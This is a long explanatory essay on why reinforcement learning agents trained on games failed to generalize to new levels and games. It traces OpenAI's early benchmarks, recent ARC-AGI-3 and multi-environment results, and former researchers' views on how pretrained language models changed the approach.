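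Models can't have read about the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games in this way, because the Foundation doesn't release them, but they could have practiced on similar puzzles. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that the company used the actual test games.

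Results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, fit that suggestion. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It described the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making its first move, but scored lower than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern is consistent with training on a particular genre of puzzle. If that is the explanation, Opus 5 shows a broader form of overfitting, in which a model learns what such puzzles are usually like instead of memorizing individual levels.

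People can also overfit a harness to a game. In a test with Duke University, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness designed by hand for one ARC-AGI-3 game. The model scored 97.1 percent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

Today's agents also use far more computing power. Running Astra on the 55 semi-private games, where it scored 62.7 percent, cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 per game, not counting the cost of training the model. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. Entries in the competition on the private games have to run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 under these limits, which isn't directly comparable with Astra's because the games and conditions differ.

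For these reasons, ARC-AGI-3 can't show how much of the improvement since 2018 comes from prior knowledge. A cleaner test would compare agents that differ only in whether they were pretrained. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence.

### Reward training in a single environment

Companies usually train language models with rewards after pretraining, so these models might overfit as OpenAI's early agents did. In research on this question, an environment is a setting, such as a simulated online shop, that contains many separate tasks. A new task in the same environment is like a new level of a game, and a new environment is like a new game.

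*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained two small language models with rewards in one environment at a time and tested them in all five. The environments were an online shop, a search engine for answering questions, a simulated household, a simple grid world and a text game about crafting items in *Minecraft*.

The models did well on new kinds of tasks within the same environment. Training on easy shopping tasks raised the larger model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The gains were much smaller in environments the models had not trained in. The smaller model improved by an average of 51 points in its training environment but by only 3.3 in the others, and the larger model improved by an average of 41 and 3.4 points, respectively.

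Some skills did carry over. Practice with the search engine raised the larger model's shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1, probably because both tasks require good search queries. But after training in the grid world, its shopping score fell to 10.3. The grid world lists the valid actions at every step, and the researchers concluded that the model had come to rely on this list.

At Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that reward training often made a model worse elsewhere. They used a version of Llama, Meta's own language model, and four environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (online shopping), Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) and SciWorld (laboratory experiments). The model almost never succeeded in SciWorld at first, so the researchers had it imitate expert play there, along with its own play in ALFWorld and WebShop. They then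 trained it with rewards in one environment at a time. These are its success rates in percent:

| Reward training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| In ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| In WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| In Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| In SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

The success rate fell in all twelve cases where the test environment differed from the training environment. Training in WebShop without the imitation stage cut the success rate in ALFWorld from 25.8 to 10.8 percent.

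Xi and colleagues found small average gains in environments where the model hadn't trained, while Liu and colleagues found losses. The two studies used different models and mostly different environments, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible. In both, nearly all of the benefit was limited to the environment where the model had trained. OpenAI's early agents hardly had the problem of losses in other environments. A pretrained model already has some skill in many environments, and reward training in one can erode its skill in the others.

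Liu and colleagues reduced the damage by adding irrelevant details, such as the color of a wall, to what the model reads during training. This resembles OpenAI's data augmentation in CoinRun. The model trained in WebShop then did about a third better in the other three environments, while the models trained in ALFWorld and Sokoban improved by only 7 and 6 percent. Having the model reason step by step before acting also helped it keep its skills in other environments, though it didn't always improve results in the environment where the model trained.

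### From 1 training environment to 256

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment much like OpenAI's CoinRun study, but varied the number of environments instead of levels. They wrote 400 environments, small programs that each generate unlimited problems of one kind and check the answers. The problems include sorting a list of numbers, solving a Sudoku and finding a path through a network. They set 50 environments aside for testing and trained four language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others, with the same training setup each time.

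All four models did better on the 50 unfamiliar environments as the number of training environments grew. A single environment could already generate as many problems as the researchers wanted, so generating more problems of the same kind could not replace adding new kinds. Zeng and colleagues noted that this agrees with OpenAI's Procgen results.

The program also made the problems harder as the model improved. A fixed range of difficulty worked less well, because the model either ran out of problems to learn from or spent much of its time on problems it couldn't solve. Procgen agents, by contrast, had benefited from a mixture of easy and hard levels.

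The same researchers designed the training and test environments, so the models may have learned something about the designers' style, as some game agents had overfitted to a level generator. But training on all 400 environments also raised one model's average on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic, written by other people, by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training on a fixed set of problems added only 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computation.

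Training on programming problems gave a similar result. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a language model trained on 20,000 generated problems from four environments did better on mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real programming problems. However, the two sets differed in more than the number of environments, so variety may not be the only reason.

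These results support OpenAI's 2016 assumption that an agent needs a wide range of tasks. However, these models started with knowledge from text, and most of the problems called for a single answer instead of a long series of actions. The results also suggest that models with prior knowledge still need varied training.

### Sutskever on models and people

Ilya Sutskever, who signed OpenAI's 2016 goals and later left to found another company, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*Ilya Sutskever*). He said this might explain why they do so well on tests but still make basic mistakes in practical work.

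Sutskever suspected that the way companies choose training environments makes this worse. They want a new model to score well when they release it, so they take inspiration from the tests when they design its reward training. If the model doesn't generalize well, its test scores then overstate what it can do elsewhere. He compared such a model to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique. Another student practices for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agreed the second would probably have the better career.

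Patel said companies could either keep adding more varied environments, as Zeng and colleagues did, or find a way of training that lets a model learn more from each one. Sutskever leaned towards the second. He accepted that evolution may have given people a large head start in seeing and moving, which fits Dubey and colleagues' results on platform games. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He took this as a sign that people have a better way of learning.

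The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because people may learn programming quickly by building on older abilities, such as language and planning. Sutskever said he had ideas about what the better way of learning might be but couldn't discuss them freely.

He made these remarks before ARC-AGI-3 came out and almost a year before Astra used fewer actions than most people on the benchmark's games. Astra's result shows that, after enough training, a model can work out some unfamiliar games in as few actions as people. It doesn't refute his claim that models need far more training data than people, because ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a model takes in the new game, not its earlier training.

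## What the results meant for generalist agents, and what OpenAI made of them

The agents that now do best at unfamiliar games start from a pretrained language model, an approach OpenAI did not expect to take in 2016. The Sonic, CoinRun and Procgen results count against its plan at the time, which was to reach general intelligence through games, but they don't prove that the plan could not work. They show that agents overfit to their training levels. It takes a good deal more reasoning, some of it weak, to conclude that games were the wrong route to general intelligence, and OpenAI's researchers did not draw that conclusion when they published the benchmarks.

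### The argument against the plan

1. A generalist RL agent has to reuse its experience in unfamiliar settings.
2. Agents trained from scratch did badly even on new levels of a game they had practiced for millions of timesteps.
3. A new game differs from an agent's training more than a new level does, so these agents would do even worse on new games.
4. Agents would need a great variety of environments to overcome this, and varied environments are expensive to build.
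5. Training agents on games was therefore not a practical route to general intelligence.

OpenAI's two statements of its goal in 2016 differ on whether an agent must reuse experience. In June, OpenAI aimed for an agent "capable enough to solve any game in our initial metric." An agent could achieve that by practicing every game in the metric, without any skill at unfamiliar ones. In December, when it announced Universe, OpenAI wanted an agent that could quickly master environments it had never met. Overfitting is a problem only for the December goal. An agent that had memorized a thousand games could still meet the June goal, but it would hardly be a step toward general intelligence, so it is fair to judge the plan by the December goal.

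### How far the failure on new levels goes

The evidence that agents did badly on new levels is strong. It comes from all three OpenAI benchmarks and from other groups' mazes and arcade games. Researchers who train ordinary PPO on Procgen still find large gaps between its scores on training levels and on new ones.

Sonic is the least clear case of poor generalization. Joint PPO averaged only about half of a perfect score on the training levels, and on many of them it never learned to get far. Yet OpenAI later wrote in its CoinRun announcement that its Sonic agents "were great at the training levels" and did poorly on the test levels without fine-tuning. CoinRun and Procgen are better evidence because agents there often mastered their training levels and still failed on new ones.

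The finding applies only to agents that had too few training levels and began with no prior knowledge. PPO solved 98.3 percent of new CoinRun levels when its supply of training levels was unlimited. *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) described learning "tabula rasa," from a blank slate, as the prevailing practice in the field. The benchmarks don't show how an agent with some prior knowledge would have done.

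### From new levels to new games

None of OpenAI's three benchmarks measured zero-shot performance on a new game, so the claim that agents would have done even worse there is an extrapolation.

The agents' failure on unfamiliar levels is weak evidence about how an agent trained on many games would do. It gives some reason to expect trouble in new games, because a new game also has new layouts, and an agent that can't cope with those will have that difficulty and others besides. But each agent that failed had trained on a single game (or, in Sonic's case, on three very similar ones). An agent that has only played CoinRun can't tell which of its habits are useful in games generally and which work only in CoinRun. OpenAI had planned to train one agent on a wide range of games, and that agent might have learned the difference.

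In Procgen, agents needed 500 to 1,000 levels before they began to generalize to new ones. If an agent needed the same number of games to begin to generalize to new games, Universe's thousand programs would have been roughly enough, while Procgen's 16 games would have been far too few. That is a large assumption, since nobody has shown that the two numbers are related. Games differ from each other much more than levels do, which might raise the number needed, but an agent might also learn more from each game than from a single level.

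Experiments outside OpenAI have tested agents on new tasks, with results ranging from weak transfer in Meta-World to quick adaptation in XLand. In his essay *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao recalls that in 2019 he built CALM, an agent for playing text-based games, from the language model GPT-2. CALM needed millions of timesteps to improve at a single game, and what it learned didn't transfer to new games. This is only one researcher's recollection, but it concerns new games rather than new levels. It is also some evidence against the idea that OpenAI's agents lacked only prior knowledge, because CALM had some from GPT-2.

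### What variety costs

Building games by hand is slow. The Procgen announcement, which lists four authors, came a year after CoinRun and added 15 games to it. At that rate, building a thousand games would take more than 60 years. This estimate is crude, since the researchers had other work that year and a larger team could have built more.

Practicing the games would have been cheap by comparison. Procgen's standard test takes about 24 hours on one graphics processor for each game. A thousand games would take

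$$1{,}000 \times 24 = 24{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours},$$

which is one day's work for a thousand processors. That assumes an agent needs no more practice per game than it gets in the standard test, and a single network learning a thousand games might need much more. Even so, on these figures the obstacle is designing the games rather than playing them.

OpenAI tried to avoid the design work by using existing games. Universe and Gym Retro each offered about a thousand, but Universe was unreliable, and every game in Gym Retro needed files to define its rewards. In 2019, OpenAI noted that the strategy games Dota and StarCraft each offer plenty of complexity in one environment, but that researchers can't experiment with them quickly and would find it even harder to use several such games at once.

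Rewards also take more human work to provide for tasks outside games, as John Schulman explained to Robin Chauhan, host of the podcast *TalkRL*, in 2022. Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI and the inventor of PPO, co-wrote the Procgen announcement with three others. He said that researchers usually write a benchmark's reward into the code, but in real use there is no such code, so people have to look at what the AI did and decide whether it was good. Summaries of reports and answers to medical questions, for example, don't come with a score as games do. An agent with general intelligence would need to learn such tasks too.

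The best objection to the cost argument is that a program can create the variety. Once written, CoinRun's generator can produce another million levels with almost no extra work. DeepMind's generator for XLand varied the goals and rules as well, but always within the same simulated world, which somebody still had to build. Generators make it easy to produce many tasks of one kind, but it is less clear that they do the same for many kinds of task.

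The conclusion that games were not a practical route to generalist agents rests on an untested extrapolation and a disputed claim about cost. It also assumes that agents must learn everything from the games. If an agent can get general knowledge elsewhere, it may need far fewer environments, and games might still be useful for teaching it to act.

### The case for scale and variety

The same benchmark results can be read as encouraging. Agents generally did better on new levels when they trained on more levels or had a larger network, and OpenAI could provide both. On this reading, the right response was to build more varied environments and train larger networks on them.

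Later work strengthens this reading. With better training methods, agents generalized much better from the same 200 levels, so the number of levels they needed in OpenAI's 2018 and 2019 experiments was not a fixed requirement. DeepMind's XLand agents and AdA trained on far more varied tasks than any OpenAI agent had, and could handle some unfamiliar ones.

Language models can also be counted in favor of OpenAI's 2016 argument that agents were narrow because their training was narrow. Schulman told Chauhan that models trained on "super diverse data sets from the internet" tend to generalize surprisingly well. If varied text made language models general, OpenAI's diagnosis was correct, and the problem was only that it had looked for variety in games. Somebody had to build or adapt every game, while people had already written the text.

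Some researchers still want to give reward a larger role from the start. *General intelligence requires reward-based pretraining* (2025) supports this with a test of language models on simple programming problems, such as printing and sorting. Models that solved these easily in Python and Java struggled in obscure programming languages with a different syntax, so their grasp of sorting apparently depended partly on the language. One of the models was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, so the test is weaker evidence about current models. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, the best score under standard conditions rose from below 1 percent in March 2026 to 62.7 percent in September.

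The case for scale is also incomplete. OpenAI's curves show that training on more levels of a game helps an agent play new levels of that game. None of them shows how performance changes with the number of games, so we can't tell from them whether training on a thousand games would have produced a generalist or an agent with a thousand separate skills. Larger networks also gave diminishing returns in CoinRun.

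### When an agent never finds a reward

More practice and a larger network also don't help an agent that never earns a reward. Andrej Karpathy met this problem at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent for Universe that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that an agent that presses keys and clicks at random finds rewards too rarely to learn from them, however much computation it uses. He said the agent first needs the internal representations that a language model gets from pretraining.

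A rough calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that a task on a website takes ten correct actions in a row, and that an agent acting at random has a 1 in 50 chance of getting each one right. Its chance of completing the task is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{50}\right)^{10} \approx 10^{-17}.$$

In 200 million timesteps it could make 20 million attempts, and it would almost certainly fail every time. Now suppose that another agent knows roughly what buttons and forms are for, and gets each action right half the time. Its chance is

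$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 0.001.$$

It succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, which is often enough for training by reward to begin.

Besides prior knowledge, another remedy is to train on easier tasks first. A web agent could start with pages that need only one click, much as Procgen's easy levels seem to have prepared agents for the hard ones. But someone has to provide easier tasks that lead gradually to the hard ones.

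Patel asked Karpathy about the opposing view, which he attributed to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In this view, animals learn about the world without language or labels, so an AI system should be able to look at a screen and work out from scratch what is going on. Karpathy answered that animals don't start from scratch. A zebra, for example, can run within minutes of birth because evolution built in that ability. He regards pretraining as a crude but practical substitute for evolution.

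Patel objected that evolution mostly provides a way of learning, while pretraining provides knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining does both. A model that learns to predict text picks up facts and also learns to recognize and continue patterns it has just been shown. He thinks the facts may even be a hindrance, because models rely on them too much and do badly when a task is unlike anything on the internet.

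If the ability to learn matters most, agents could also acquire it from sources other than text. AdA learned to adapt to new tasks by practicing on billions of others, without pretraining on text. The benchmark results don't show which approach works better, because all of the agents tested started without either kind of training.

### What OpenAI concluded at the time

OpenAI responded to each set of poor results by calling for more work on generalization. When the Retro Contest ended in June 2018, OpenAI wrote that there was "a long way to go," because the winner had scored less than half of the theoretical maximum. It took this as a sign that the Sonic benchmark was a good problem for researchers to "double down on."

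In the CoinRun announcement that December, OpenAI wrote that even agents that solve complex tasks struggle to transfer their experience to new environments. Its main complaint was that researchers still tested agents in the same environments where the agents had trained. It suggested that others study how the number of levels an agent needs depends on the complexity of the environment, whether different kinds of memory help, and how to combine methods for reducing overfitting. It expected the lessons from CoinRun to apply in more complex settings and hoped to use such benchmarks to work toward "more generalizable agents."

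A year later, when OpenAI announced Procgen, its researchers wrote that they had learned how hard generalization is from the Retro Contest, where agents "continually failed to generalize." CoinRun had made the difficulty clearer. They concluded that standard benchmarks need much more diversity within each environment. Procgen had become the standard research platform of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, and the announcement invited people who wanted to help develop diverse environments to apply for a job.

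OpenAI's researchers did not seem to be giving up on games. In December 2019, they were asking for more varied environments, in line with the case for scale and variety. But an announcement for a new benchmark is unlikely to express doubts about it, and this one reflects the views of one team rather than the whole company. OpenAI was already working on language models, having introduced GPT-2 earlier that year. None of the three announcements mentions the 2016 goal of a single agent for a wide variety of games.

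### What researchers who were there have said since

No known document ties the three benchmarks to OpenAI's later change of direction. Several people who worked there have explained the change, but they discuss games in general or other projects.

Karpathy is the most critical. He told Patel that the whole field's turn to reinforcement learning on games was "a misstep," one that early OpenAI shared. He had always been suspicious of games as a path to general intelligence. He wanted a system that could do office work in the real digital world, as an accountant does, and he couldn't see how games would lead to that. But he also considers his own web project a mistake, because there were no language models to build on yet.

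Karpathy's examples are Atari and Universe, and he explains a different failure from the one the benchmarks measured. The agents in CoinRun learned their training levels and then failed on new ones, while the agents he describes couldn't learn the task at all. Both lacked knowledge that a person would bring to the task, but his explanation doesn't depend on anyone having measured a generalization gap.

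Schulman, who co-wrote OpenAI's reports on the Retro Contest and Procgen, comes closest to making the connection. In 2022, he told Chauhan that the way language models generalize is surprising to those who remember when everything was "trained from scratch and very fragile." He may have been thinking of the Procgen agents, but he didn't name them, and his remark was about machine learning in general.

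When Chauhan asked why he had moved to training language models with human feedback, Schulman said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had amazed him, and that the next challenge was to make such models useful. He didn't mention fragile agents. He was still interested in reinforcement learning, but said that "solving RL benchmarks isn't the end of the story."

He also described OpenAI's return to an early idea, training agents to use a web browser. Its World of Bits project had tried to do this using the pixels on the screen. It was "way too early," he said, and OpenAI dropped it for several years. In 2021 OpenAI tried again with WebGPT, a language model that could search the web, click on links and quote what it found. WebGPT worked with the text of web pages instead of pixels. It learned first by imitating people, and then from rewards based on people's judgments of its answers.

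Karl Cobbe, Christopher Hesse, Jacob Hilton and Schulman, who wrote the Procgen announcement, all also co-wrote WebGPT. They moved from games to language models within about two years and kept their methods. Schulman went on to lead the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to Kara Manke of UC Berkeley. He said in 2022 that researchers were still using PPO in much the same form as the original, and he called reinforcement learning an "almost essential" part of building general intelligence. But the group no longer started from a blank network. Schulman explained that a pretrained model is already so capable that reward training needs to make only fairly small changes to it.

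Ashvin Nair was an intern at OpenAI in 2017 and later worked on its reasoning models. In Latent Space's interview *State of RL/Reasoning*, he gives his reasons why most reinforcement learning research between 2017 and 2022 didn't succeed. One is "overfitting to benchmarks," by which he probably means researchers tuning their methods to a particular test, not agents memorizing levels. His other reasons are that the methods had too many hidden settings to adjust and that researchers rewarded complicated ideas over simple ones that generalize. The contest results fit his point about settings, since carefully tuned standard methods did well in both the Retro Contest and the Procgen competition.

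### Testimony and emails from Musk v. OpenAI

In the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's founders mainly discussed Dota 2 when they testified about games. An OpenAI system had beaten a top professional at Dota 2 in 2017. According to WTOP News' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), Altman testified that the victory felt like proof that reinforcement learning "could take on an enormously complex task." Sutskever said the win began a discussion about creating a for-profit company, because "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer."

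In its own account of the dispute, OpenAI likewise writes that its 2017 work on Dota showed it would need far more computing power than it had imagined. That July, Sutskever told Musk that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially each year. According to an email in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of the founders' correspondence, 95 percent of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly.

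The founders had therefore drawn a lesson about scale before the Sonic benchmark existed, but they had drawn it from a single game, Dota. The system got very good at Dota, and its victories couldn't show whether it had learned anything useful for another game.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly testified about language models instead. According to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026), he said Musk called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that children on the internet could do better.

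The absence of the benchmarks from this testimony shows little, because the case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable mission, and the lawyers had little reason to ask about generalization gaps. The correspondence is also extensive, and other internal documents remain private. Between them, the founders and researchers give other reasons for the change: the need for far more computing power, rewards that were too rare or too hard to define, and the unexpected success of GPT-3.

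### Yao's account of the missing piece

Yao gives the clearest version of the view that OpenAI's agents lacked prior knowledge. He is a later commentator on OpenAI's early plan, and completed his doctorate at Princeton in 2024 with a dissertation, *Language Agents*, on agents built from language models.

*The Second Half* divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the priors (what an agent knows before training starts). Researchers had long concentrated on algorithms. According to the essay, OpenAI initially planned to turn the digital world into a set of environments and then solve them with good algorithms. The essay calls this a good plan that didn't entirely work. OpenAI made great progress with Dota and robot hands but never came close to solving web navigation, and agents trained in one domain didn't transfer to another. The essay says it became clear only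 after GPT-2 or GPT-3 that the missing piece was priors.

This comes close to the argument against the plan, but Yao doesn't cite the Sonic benchmark, CoinRun or Procgen, and he gives no measurements of transfer between domains. He also describes a lesson people learned from the success of language models. That doesn't show they could have learned it in 2019 from agents that failed on new levels, because those failures could equally be explained by a shortage of training levels.

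Yao also thought that prior knowledge wasn't enough. CALM started from a language model and still couldn't transfer its skill to a new game, while people do much better at a new game without practice. He concluded that the difference was reasoning. Before choosing where to go in a text game, a person can think that the dungeon is dangerous, that a weapon would help and that one of the locked chests may contain one. Yao therefore came to treat thinking as another kind of action an agent can take.

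In classical reinforcement learning theory, letting an agent think should make learning harder, because the possible thoughts are endless and none of them changes the game. Yao compares it to looking for a prize in one of two boxes after someone has added infinitely many empty ones. He suggests that pretraining on language makes the search manageable because the model has already seen which thoughts tend to be useful, but he admits he can't fully explain why it works.
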